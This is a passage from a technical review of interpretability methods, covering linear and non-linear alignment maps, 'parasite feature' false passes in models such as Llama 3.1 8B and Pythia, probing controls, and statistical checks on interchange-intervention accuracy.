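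Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the ring might represent time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift. However, clock times moved the hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases about the weather caused similar shifts. Moving the hidden state halfway to the next day changed Llama's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the plane of the ring changed it by one to two hours.

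Clock time and weekday vary along almost perpendicular directions (the main axis for clock time is at 88 degrees to the weekday plane), so a rotation can give them separate coordinates, which is a point in favour of linear alignment maps.

### Whether 2026 work has found an exception

In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that no known causal variable in a pretrained language model had a non-linear encoding. None of the 2026 studies above provides a clear exception. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues list the work on circles and curves, including the papers by Wurgaft, Feucht and Bhalla, as part of the growing evidence that representations may go beyond the linear hypothesis. That is fair if "linear" means one direction per concept, but these representations are linear by the definition Sutter and colleagues gave in 2025, which allows a subspace of any size. Feucht and colleagues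 located their variables with a linear map.

The carry digit in Llama 3.1 8B may still be an example of a variable that linear maps can't find, since rotations failed to find it. But there is no direct evidence that Llama uses a carry at all.

Gupta and colleagues' results on uncertainty may be the best lead. They gave Llama sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. As the wording became more balanced, the hidden state stayed near one day's angle and moved inwards, rather than along the ring to the other day. With evenly balanced wording, it was 21–27% closer to the centre than with wording that committed to one day. Engels and colleagues had already placed Mistral's hidden state at points all over the weekday plane and concluded that the angle encodes the day.

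If the angle encodes the day and the distance from the centre encodes the model's confidence, no linear map can separate the two variables within the plane. Suppose the model assigns high probability to Monday on the base input and splits its probability between Thursday and Friday on the source input. Copying the plane from source to base transfers the lower confidence along with the day. To change only the day, the map would have to use polar coordinates. None of these studies tried that swap, and Gupta and colleagues did not test whether Llama uses the distance from the centre. The model might also represent confidence elsewhere.

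### The circularity problem

Linear maps have often found the variables researchers were looking for, from equality verdicts in small networks to arithmetic inputs in Llama. But researchers mostly search with linear methods, so most of the variables they find will be stored linearly, regardless of how many of a network's variables actually are. Csordás and colleagues warn that the field is converging on methods that can find only linearly stored variables.

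The success of a non-linear method doesn't show that the encoding is non-linear either. In the table for the recurrent networks, the intervention designed for onions scored 94% on networks of size 1,024, where linear maps had found separate directions for every position. Someone who tried only the onion intervention could easily have concluded that these networks also store sequences as onions. Csordás and colleagues think the intervention works because the large networks also close their gates in order, which vectors of changing size can imitate.

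It is also hard to say what storing a variable non-linearly means. In hierarchical equality, the first two items determine whether they match before the network has done anything. A non-linear map can describe the pair (x₁, x₂) by the verdict B₁ and the first item x₁. To swap the verdict, it keeps x₁ and changes x₂ if necessary. With items of 0 and 1, every swap succeeds on any network that answers correctly. One could say that the input stores the verdict non-linearly, but it seems more natural to say that the network hasn't computed it yet. (A linear map could pass as well, by copying both items, much as DAS did with the two nouns in BERT.)

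A score from swaps can therefore support a claim about encoding only alongside evidence that doesn't depend on the map. The gates of the recurrent networks are one example. Engels and colleagues provide another. They also found a weekday plane with a sparse autoencoder, which was trained to reconstruct Mistral's hidden states and not on the weekday task. After an intervention in this plane at layer 8, the odds of the new answer over the old one were about 7 to 1, compared with 13 to 1 for a probe fitted to the task. When they moved both to layer 6, the probe fitted at layer 8 stopped working, while the autoencoder's plane still gave odds of about 10 to 1. However, this kind of autoencoder is built on the assumption that hidden states are sums of directions, so even this evidence still relies on the linear assumption.

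Wurgaft and colleagues suggest applying the same idea to curves, by taking the coordinates for an alignment from a curve or surface fitted to the hidden states that ordinary inputs produce. This approach should help exclude the contrived maps in the 2025 theorem. The fit still depends on the researchers' choices, because they decided which hidden states to average and used the known order of the days, months, letters and ages to connect the averages.

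## November 2026: false passes with linear maps

A linear alignment map can pass the test falsely even if the network stores every variable linearly. In November 2026, Sutter and colleagues trained linear maps that seemed to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether a language model continued with a singular or a plural verb. English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one. They also found a map for the carry digit in Llama 3.1 8B, which rotations had failed to locate in MIB, and concluded that this pass was false too. They call such a false pass a parasite feature.

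### Reading one direction and writing another

A parasite feature needs two directions in the space of hidden states. The discriminative direction separates the inputs into two groups. It is a vector d of length 1 such that, for some threshold δ_d > 0, every hidden state h satisfies d·h > δ_d in one group and d·h < −δ_d in the other. The steering direction, t, changes the network's output. Whenever t·h is above a threshold δ_t, the network gives the answer that the algorithm gives when its variable is 1, and whenever t·h < −δ_t, it gives the answer for 0.

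A genuine variable can have both properties. Hidden states for singular and plural subjects might lie on opposite sides of the space, and moving a state across might change the verb. In a parasite feature, the network uses the two directions for unrelated purposes, and only the alignment map connects them.

In this example, a hidden state has two coordinates, (gender, number). Gender is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and nothing later in the network uses it. The network outputs a plural verb if the number coordinate is above 0 and a singular verb otherwise. Both nouns are singular, so "man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1). The algorithm we want to fit has the subject's gender as its only variable, and outputs a singular verb for men and a plural verb for women.

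A linear map can use the coordinates z₁ = gender + number and z₂ = gender. "Man" then becomes (−2, −1) and "woman" becomes (0, 1). If we copy z₁ from "woman" into "man" and keep z₂, we get (0, −1). In the original coordinates, this state has gender z₂ = −1 and number z₁ − z₂ = 1, so the network outputs a plural verb, as the algorithm requires.

| Source | Base | New hidden state | Network's verb | Algorithm's verb |
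|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | man | (−1, 1) | plural | plural |
| man | woman | (1, −3) | singular | singular |
| man | man | (−1, −1) | singular | singular |
| woman | woman | (1, −1) | singular | plural |

With any linear map, swapping one coordinate from source s to base b gives

h* = h(b) + (r · (h(s) − h(b))) w

where r is the direction the map reads and w is the direction it writes to. In this example r is (1, 1) and w is (0, 1). "Man" and "woman" differ only in gender, so the map reads a difference of 2 that comes entirely from gender, then adds it to number.

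A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, v = (cos α, sin α). It reads a difference of 2 cos α and writes the fraction sin α of that to number, so "man" ends up with

number = −1 + 2 cos α sin α = −1 + sin 2α

The highest possible value is 0, at 45 degrees. That is on the boundary, and a plural verb requires a value above it. Copying both coordinates doesn't produce a plural verb either, because it turns "man" into "woman", which also gets a singular verb.

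### Swaps between two women

In the last row of the table, base and source are the same sentence, so the swap changes nothing, whichever invertible map is used. The network still outputs a singular verb, but the algorithm's output is plural, so the row counts as a failure. IIA in this example is therefore 75%, compared with 50% for a swap that does nothing. A model that never follows the false rule on its own can't reach 100% IIA for that rule.

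Sutter and colleagues score their experiment differently. When base and source have the same gender, their training target is no change in the output. When the genders differ, they use the log odds from CausalGym, whose own pairs always differed in the feature under study. Arora and colleagues define this measure for a base verb and a source verb as

log [ P(base verb) / P(source verb) × P*(source verb) / P*(base verb) ]

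where P is the model's probability before the swap and P* is its probability after. The measure rises as the source's verb gains on the base's verb, even if it never becomes the more likely of the two. By this standard all four swaps in the table behave correctly, since number rises by 2, falls by 2 and twice stays where it was. But this is an easier test than IIA.

### When a linear map can do this

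The theorem in the 2026 paper gives conditions under which a suitable map exists. Let *max* be the largest value of |t·h| on any ordinary input, *gap* the smallest distance between |t·h| and the threshold δ_t, and *spread* the largest difference along d between two states in the same group. If d and t are not parallel, the condition is

gap / spread > (max + δ_t) / (2δ_d)

The inequality requires the two groups to be far apart along the discriminative direction compared with the differences within each group. The map reads along d and multiplies the reading by some factor k, and the result appears along t. States from different groups are more than 2δ_d apart, so a swap between them moves the state along t by more than 2δ_d × k. If 2δ_d × k is at least max + δ_t, the swap crosses the threshold from any starting point. States from the same group differ by at most *spread*, so k × *spread*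 must stay below *gap* to keep the output unchanged. A k that meets both conditions exists if the inequality holds.

Suppose the gender values in the example range from 0.9 to 1.1 for women and from −1.1 to −0.9 for men, and δ_t is 0.1. Then *spread* is 0.2, *gap* is 0.9 and *max* is 1. The left side is 4.5 and the right side is about 0.61, so any factor between those two values works.

The theorem also requires the network to give the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, a condition the paper doesn't list. For swaps within a group, the proof shows only that the output stays the same, which matches the algorithm only if the original output already did. The swap between two women is an example of the mismatch that otherwise results. The 2025 theorem included this condition explicitly. Llama meets it almost perfectly on two-digit addition, so the omission matters for the gender example but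 hardly at all for the carry digit.

Rotations need stricter conditions because they can't amplify what they read. Sutter and colleagues require

δ_d > max + δ_t

and also that the spreads within a group along d and along t add up to less than twice the gap. With gender values of −1 and 1, the first condition fails, because δ_d must be below 1 and *max* is already 1. With values of −2 and 2, the same 45-degree rotation would raise number from −1 to 1 and produce a plural verb. (The published proof builds its rotation from the difference of the two directions, which pushes the output the wrong way. Their sum gives the stated result.) Using only rotations therefore makes parasite features less likely, but a network that separates two groups widely enough can still have them.

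### Gender and verb number in Pythia 1B

The experiments used maps that are barely more flexible than rotations. A "rotation+linear" map first rotates the whole hidden state, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates. In practice, the second step only stretches or shrinks that plane along two perpendicular axes. It adds three parameters to a rotation that has millions, but it lets the map read one direction and write to another.

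The first experiment gave Pythia 1B phrases such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", and trained maps to link the woman to "are". Each intervention swapped one coordinate at the subject's last token, with 400 pairs used for training and 50 others for testing. Rotations had some effect, but rotation+linear maps had a stronger one across layers, peaking at layer 4.

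In Qwen2 1.5B, the best log odds were 2.83 for rotation+linear maps and 2.03 for rotations, so the swaps multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 Medium, the best scores were 2.46 for rotation+linear maps and 2.53 for rotations, so a plain rotation did just as well on a rule that English doesn't have. At layer 13 of that model, the rotation scored 2.13 and the rotation+linear map only 0.92. Every rotation is also a rotation+linear map, so the training must have missed better maps, and a low score here doesn't rule out a parasite.

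CausalGym had already used rotations to make gender control whether a model predicts "dog" or "give", so it isn't surprising that DAS can link gender to a verb. The 2026 paper adds an explanation of how the link works and a way to recognise it.

Another task shows that testing on new words doesn't expose these links. Llama 3.1 8B classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. The map was trained to associate entertainment with "positive" and food with "negative", regardless of the adjectives. On nouns and adjectives absent from training, swapping the topic at layer 22 made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. As with "dog" and "give", the map probably only had to connect an existing distinction to a new output.

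### The carry digit in Llama 3.1 8B

Many researchers would propose that a model carries a one when it adds, though none would seriously propose that gender controls verb number. Sutter and colleagues trained maps to swap the carry between two-digit sums, which should change the answer by 10 whenever the two carries differ. They swapped one coordinate at the last token of the question, using 34,400 pairs for training and 1,000 others for testing. Rotations again failed to align the carry reliably, but rotation+linear maps succeeded, with the best results at layer 20.

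This result is weak evidence that Llama uses a carry. It could mean that Llama stores the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate, as Mueller and colleagues had suggested. But using the same layer and the same signal (whether the ones digits produce a carry), the researchers also trained maps to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. All of these maps reached at least 96.6% accuracy, even though no sensible algorithm for addition would add 3, for example, to the answer because there is a carry.

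The choice of layer also matters. Feucht and colleagues located Llama's addition at layer 18, so by layer 20 a map may be editing a finished answer. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found something similar in the earlier Llama 3 8B on three-digit sums. Up to layer 16, copying the hidden states of all tokens except the last carried the answer over to another question, while from layer 17 copying the last token's alone was enough. Yan could then change single digits of the answer by adding and subtracting directions at that token, for example to turn 423 into 453. A direction for changing the tens digit that was learned with one hundreds digit usually failed with another unless Yan rotated it first. The model and task differ, but the result makes it plausible that late layers contain directions that can raise or lower an answer by ten without any carry.

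### What happens across the whole plane

The two coordinates in the linear step form a plane, so the geometry can be drawn. For each of many points in the plane, the researchers took a random test prompt, moved its hidden state to that point and recorded how the output changed.

In both experiments, the prompts formed two clean groups along one diagonal: men and women in one, and sums with and without a carry in the other. Moving along the other diagonal changed the output, towards singular or plural verbs in the first experiment and down or up by ten in the second. Both groups of prompts lay in a middle region where the output didn't change. The same kind of map, trained for comparison on genuine number agreement, had a log odds of 4.3 at layer 2. In this case, singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones.

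The drawing implies that moving a "man" prompt to where the "woman" prompts lie has no effect, but copying only one of the two coordinates does have an effect. The same is true of (−1, −1) and (1, −1) in the small example. Makelov and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in GPT-2, where swapping one direction worked but swapping the whole block containing it did not.

In the picture for addition, each point was tested with a random prompt, so the region that adds ten seems to do so even when the sum already includes a carry. A carry that is either 0 or 1 couldn't have that effect.

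As a final check, Sutter and colleagues removed the plane from Llama's hidden state at layer 20 and let the model finish. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing a random plane instead gave 99.12% on average across ten trials, with a variation of 0.13 points. They caution that language models can compensate for missing components, so the small drop is strong evidence that Llama doesn't need the plane, but not proof that it doesn't use it. If Llama has already added the numbers by layer 18, removing a leftover trace of the carry at layer 20 would do little harm even if the model had used the carry earlier. They couldn't run this check for gender and verb number because the model doesn't perform that task.

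### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Parasite features are one example of the problems that arise when swaps create unusual hidden states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such states are hard to avoid. If ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes never has this problem. They also measured hidden states in language models and found that three common methods, including Boundless DAS, produced states that differed from the ordinary ones.

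Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it lies in directions that later computation ignores, because the network then behaves as if nothing unusual had happened. A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. One of their examples has a unit that computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and is 0 for every ordinary member of classes A and B. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One B state, (0, 0, 1, 0), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, while the two units that normally recognise class A stay at 0. The network answers "A", but by a route that no real A ever takes. Pernicious changes can also be dormant, with no visible effect until the context changes.

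Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. An unusual route to the output may be fine if someone only wants to control that output, but not if they want to explain how the network normally works. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful divergences from harmless ones, but they found a way to reduce divergence overall. They penalise DAS for the distance between a swapped state and the average of ordinary states that have the variable values the swap should produce. On the price-bounds task, a small penalty brought swapped states closer to ordinary ones without lowering IIA. They stress that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

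Sutter and colleagues classify parasite features as a kind of pernicious divergence, though here the steering direction can be one the network uses all the time. In the small example, copying z₁ from "woman" into "man" gives (−1, 1), the same state "men" would produce. That state is unusual only for a sentence about one man, so a check for off-distribution states wouldn't detect it.

Experiments in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) also suggest that distance from ordinary states is a poor warning sign. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all ordinary prompts, and by switching them off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had depended on them. In a task about "he" and "she", successes that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to ordinary states than genuine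 successes were. When they trained DAS on the altered models, 81–100% of its successes in that task came mainly through the pathways, except with one type of pathway designed to keep every neuron within its normal range.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard methods depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. But in one of these models, Qwen2.5 7B, about 30% of DAS's few successes on subject-verb agreement looked suspicious when Liu and Chen barred it from the direction it had first found and from the main directions of variation. These figures are weak evidence of how common parasite features are, because the check for out-of-range neurons caught at most 2.6% of false successes when the planted pathway kept each neuron within its range. A parasite that writes to a direction the model normally uses may also keep neurons within their range.

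### Is "causally unrelated" clear enough?

The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent, a term Sutter and colleagues admit they use informally. They offer two conditions that they think are generally sufficient, though neither is necessary. The first is that the directions concern things that are unrelated in the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second is that the directions don't interact inside the network, so that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the boundary at which the steering direction changes the output.

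The definition is hardly needed for the gender experiment. The model uses a singular verb after both "man" and "woman", so its ordinary behaviour already rules out the false rule.

The carry digit is a harder case because a carry and a change of ten are obviously related. The argument therefore depends on what happens inside the network, where the evidence is less direct. Perpendicular directions are one possible sign of independence, but Wu and colleagues argued against Makelov and colleagues that even when a variable is genuine, the directions in which it varies need not match the directions that later layers read. Angles also depend on the coordinates, since an invertible linear map can turn almost any angle into a right angle.

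Testing directly for interaction is also difficult, because the measured effect of replacing one component partly reflects the states of the others (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*). In GPT-2's circuit for choosing between names, this made some components look unimportant and others more important than they were. So if moving a state along the discriminative direction changes nothing, that shows independence only in the states tested.

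A more concrete test is whether the variable, on ordinary inputs, moves the hidden state in the direction that the swap uses to change the output. It does for genuine number agreement, but apparently not for gender or the carry at layer 20. This test seems a better basis for the argument than a general notion of unrelatedness. Together with the maps that changed the answer by 1 to 9, it makes a strong case that the carry result is a false pass. Llama could still compute a carry at an earlier layer or, as Sutter and colleagues note, store it non-linearly.

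## Ways to make a high score mean something

Researchers had faced much the same problem with probes, the small classifiers that read a property from a network's hidden states. Hewitt and Liang pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that if a hidden state preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The 2025 theorem also relies on hidden states preserving everything about the input.

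### What the probing debate tried

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They called this a control task and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. CausalGym later adapted this measure for swaps.

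| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real labels, but over 20 points more accurate on random ones. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse the ranking of two layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

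Control accuracy may depend on the network as well as the probe, which would make selectivity hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it a single label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

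*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) argues that accuracy and simplicity are both misleading on their own. The most accurate probe mainly measures what the original sentence contains. If simplicity comes first, the best representation is often one that only identifies the word, and even random representations beat BERT. The paper therefore plots accuracy against complexity and keeps the probes that no other probe beats on both. On simple tasks, fastText, which ignores context, still looked better than BERT. BERT had a clear advantage only in parsing whole sentences, so the paper concludes that the usual tasks are too easy.

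Voita and Titov proposed combining the two quantities in 2020, using the number of bits needed to describe the labels with the probe's help:

total bits = −log₂ p(labels | hidden states, W) − log₂ p(W)

W stands for the probe's weights. The first term is large if the probe predicts badly, and the second is large if the probe is complicated. But p(W) is a prior, a judgement made in advance about which probes count as simple, and Pimentel and colleagues noted that one can always choose a prior that favours a particular probe.

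Controls, measures of complexity and priors did not settle how to interpret a probe's score, because researchers still had to choose which ones to use. Alignment maps add another difficulty because they write to the hidden state as well as read it, so a map can create a connection that the network doesn't otherwise have.

### Limits on the map and controls on the search

The easiest way to get a false pass is to try more and more flexible maps until one succeeds. Fixing the class of maps in advance prevents this, and choosing linear maps also blocks the theorem's construction. However, linear maps don't prevent parasite features, and they can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, as the small recurrent networks did. Fixing the class also leaves other choices open, such as the layer and token position, and Alpaca's 90% was the best score from many combinations of these choices.

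Running the same search on an untrained network exposes maps that do the task themselves, such as the RevNets that scored 100% on random Pythia models. But an untrained network has no learned features for a map to misuse, such as a general distinction between male and female nouns. A low score there therefore can't rule out a map that connects gender to verbs in the trained model. Training the swap to produce "dog" and "give" tests for such a map, because it keeps the trained network and changes only the target.

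Neither control provides a pass mark. Suppose the trained network scores 95% and the untrained one 70%. Subtracting the second score from the first assumes that the map contributes equally to both, but it may contribute much less to the trained network's score.

Researchers can also report IIA for maps of increasing flexibility, much as Pimentel and colleagues did for probes. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, the trained Pythia model needed a less flexible map than the untrained one, which a single score from the largest map would not have shown. But a parasite feature may need only three more parameters than a rotation, so it would look almost as simple as a genuine variable.

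Even the simplest map can produce a misleadingly high score. In the hierarchical equality task, copying a pair of raw input items can have the same effect as swapping the verdict on whether they are equal, even though the network hasn't computed that verdict yet. Treating this as evidence that the network represents the verdict is the same mistake as preferring a representation that only identifies the word.

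Testing the map on new inputs is more demanding if they differ in kind from the ones used to fit it. Testing with new names exposed one false pass on an untrained network, but testing with new random items did not expose another.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues used this idea to predict errors. They used DAS to locate variables in Llama 3 8B Instruct on ordinary questions. They then changed the questions in ways that shouldn't matter, such as replacing dollars with lira, and tried to predict which of the new questions Llama would get right. Geiger and colleagues cite this paper in their reply to the theorem.

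Their main method copies the variable from an unfamiliar question x into k familiar questions that Llama answers correctly:

score = (1/k) × Σ 1[ N(bᵢ; U ← U(x)) = A(bᵢ; V ← v) ]

The familiar questions are b₁ to b_k, and v is the value the variable should have for x. If a value taken from a lira question works properly in dollar questions, Llama has probably processed the lira price in the usual way, and its answer to the lira question is probably right.

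The table shows how well several methods separated right answers from wrong ones. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Change to the questions | Llama's accuracy, before and after | Llama's confidence, best version | Probe at the last token | Swapping the located variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
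| Prices in another currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Choosing between names, in another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Facts about entities, with different worked examples | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, with distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Swapping did best on 8 of the 10 changes tested. On ordinary price questions, a probe trained to recognise right and wrong answers did better than swapping (0.96 against 0.91), but it became much less reliable when the currency changed. The same kind of probe applied to the located variable scored only 0.69 on the new currency. So knowing where the variable was did not fully explain swapping's advantage. Testing whether the variable's value still worked in other questions seems to have mattered too.

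Locations with higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but this stopped being true as IIA approached 100%. Some locations in early layers had very high IIA but predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues think Llama computes those values easily whether or not its final answer is right. They suggest choosing between locations with similar IIA by how well each one predicts.

The results show that a good alignment can be useful for prediction, but they don't rule out that a false one can be too. Huang and colleagues used algorithms that earlier work had supported, located the variables with linear maps, and did not test contrived maps. A useful test would be to apply the same method to the parasite feature for the carry digit. If that feature works equally well on sums Llama gets right and sums it gets wrong, it should predict nothing.

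### Separating the inputs that fit from those that don't

The method in *Bucketing the Good Apples* looks for the inputs on which an algorithm fits, in four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment by any method, such as DAS.
3. Link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions for every variable, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
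4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest fully linked group is too slow when there are many inputs, so the search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and adds one input at a time.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is true or false. DAS found a location for the final answer with an IIA of about 78%. In the group of inputs that fitted best, "o₁ and o₂" was almost always false, which makes the answer equal to o₃. This suggests the location held o₃ instead of the final answer.

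Each o is true half the time, so if the location holds only o₃, the expected IIA is about 81%. A swap gives the source's answer whenever the source's o₃ is true, which accounts for 50%. When the source's o₃ is false, the swap gives that answer only if base and source agree on "o₁ and o₂", which has a probability of (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%. This case also occurs half the time, so it adds 31.25%.

The researchers then added "o₁ and o₂" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which led them to o₁. They concluded that the network computes "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" and not the equivalent "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)". That conclusion depends on the limited maps they used, since Sutter and colleagues' RevNets had fitted both formulas in a similar pair.

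The method also worked on a retrieval task in Gemma-2 2B. The prompt lists ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were linked, but in most inputs in the group that fitted the hypothesis, the question was about one of the first three statements or the last. A classifier based on the model's internal features selected new inputs on which IIA was 98%.

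Some groups have a high IIA for a trivial reason. For the language spoken in a city, an alignment in Llama 3.1 8B had an overall IIA of 14.3%, yet the search found separate groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98%. Copying the language from one English-speaking city to another shouldn't change the answer, so a location with no influence on the answer would also score high. The researchers correctly took this as a failure of the alignment, since swaps between languages didn't work. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues required each group to contain a swap that changes the answer, a rule that would help filter out such groups.

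Bucketing can't help with a false alignment map that succeeds on every pair of inputs. A RevNet with an IIA of 100% links every pair, so there are no failures to examine.

### A guarantee on the score

If a researcher tests 100 random swaps, checks the score, and continues only if it is disappointing, an ordinary confidence interval isn't valid. Each check is another chance to stop on a score that is high by luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this problem.

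The researcher first has to state how the inputs and swaps will be drawn, since the score is an average over that choice. If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, the true average lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. With 5,000 swaps and δ at 0.05, that is 1.9 percentage points. To allow for checking after every swap, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²). These values add up to δ over all n, so the total risk of error stays at 5%. The margin at 5,000 swaps grows to 4.6 points.

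A second method needs far fewer swaps. It imagines a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets against a proposed failure rate m. After n swaps the capital is

K = (1 + λ₁(y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(yₙ − m))

where y is 1 if a swap fails and 0 if it succeeds. The gambler sets each bet λ between −½ and ½, using only earlier results. If m is the true failure rate, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore reject m as soon as it does.

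To show that IIA is above 90%, the gambler bets that fewer than 10% of swaps fail. With the largest bet, each success multiplies the capital by 1.05, so 62 successes in a row are enough. The actual procedure starts with smaller bets. In one of Asiaee's tests where every swap succeeded, it needed 64 swaps, while the simpler method needed 889.

Asiaee also showed how much the score depends on the choice of swaps. He reduced a layer of an image classifier from 512 units to 256 and compared the smaller network with the original. The two agreed 99.0% of the time when each swap copied about a tenth of the retained units, but 68.9% of the time when it copied about half. A score therefore means little without the rule for choosing swaps.

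Searching many locations requires a further correction, because a researcher who tries 32 layers and 10 token positions has 320 chances to get a high score by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted false-positive rate by 320.

Certifying an IIA score does not rule out a false map. A RevNet fitted to an untrained Pythia model could easily be correctly certified as having an IIA above 90%. Asiaee acknowledges that the method addresses how to estimate a score, not whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

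### Which changes to a map are harmless

Part of a map's flexibility makes no difference to the test. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger consider coordinates that already fall into blocks, with one block for each variable of an algorithm. They asked which invertible changes of coordinates T are guaranteed to preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks, and proved that they are exactly those of the form

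T = σ ∘ D

D applies a separate invertible function inside each block. σ only reorders the coordinates, and the researcher updates the record of which coordinates belong to which variable.

An interchange intervention swaps a whole block of coordinates, so transforming the coordinates within a block before the swap and undoing the transformation afterwards doesn't change the result. Any advantage that a RevNet has over a rotation must therefore come from how it mixes the swapped coordinates with the others. This means parameter counts can be misleading, because a million parameters that act only within one block have no effect on the score, while the three that produce a parasite feature can inflate it.

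Zaghw and colleagues illustrate mixing with

T(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂)

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 otherwise. In the original coordinates, an intervention might set x₁ to 0. In the new ones, the same intervention copies the second coordinate into the first, so it no longer sets anything to a fixed value. The contrived map for the circuit with D₁ and D₂ mixes its variables in nearly the same way.

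Mixing isn't always a fault, though. The rotation that recovers p and q in the AND network has to mix both neurons. The theorem assumes that the blocks already have the right meaning, so researchers can't use it to judge whether the map that produced them was a good one. A change outside the permitted class must also break at least one abstraction, but it may preserve others.

They also ran a small experiment with autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. They trained a reference model and ten others on artificial data, then discarded six of the ten for poor reconstruction. In the remaining four, edits transferred from the reference model had almost the intended effect, with errors of at most 1.2% on a normalised scale. The experiment used labelled examples to match blocks to concepts, which is the hardest step to check in a language model.

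In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an algorithm without using alignment maps or specifying the algorithm. They create variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether a network's hidden states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. On networks hand-built to recognise permutations, the average similarity score was 0.43 among four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between these and two counting algorithms. This comparison could provide separate evidence about a suspicious alignment, but it requires knowing which parts of each network don't matter for the task.

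### Accepting an explanation from someone else

Suppose someone supplies an algorithm, an alignment map and an IIA of 98%. The supplier might be a colleague or an AI system that ran the search automatically. An automated search can try thousands of combinations before it reports one, so the recipient needs the map itself and a record of the search. They should draw their own test swaps after receiving the map, so that nobody could have fitted it to them. They should also ask:

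- How many algorithms, layers, token positions, kinds of map and training runs did the search cover, and what did the supplier fix in advance?
- What is the IIA on swaps that should change the answer? A swap that does nothing can score 50% overall, but it scores 0% on these.
- How well did the same search do on an untrained network, and on the trained network with an algorithm nobody believes, such as adding 3 whenever there is a carry?
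- On which inputs do swaps fail, and do those inputs have something in common?
- If the map singles out a small plane in the hidden state, what happens to the output across that plane, and does the network still do the task without it?
- What does the algorithm predict for a kind of input that played no part in the search, and would a rival algorithm predict something different?

For the last question, the supplier should write down the prediction before anyone runs the network, and the recipient should choose the inputs, because even an honest supplier may tend to choose inputs like those on which the map already works. If the supplier can't provide the map, the recipient can still test the algorithm's predictions about ordinary outputs but can't check the 98% score.
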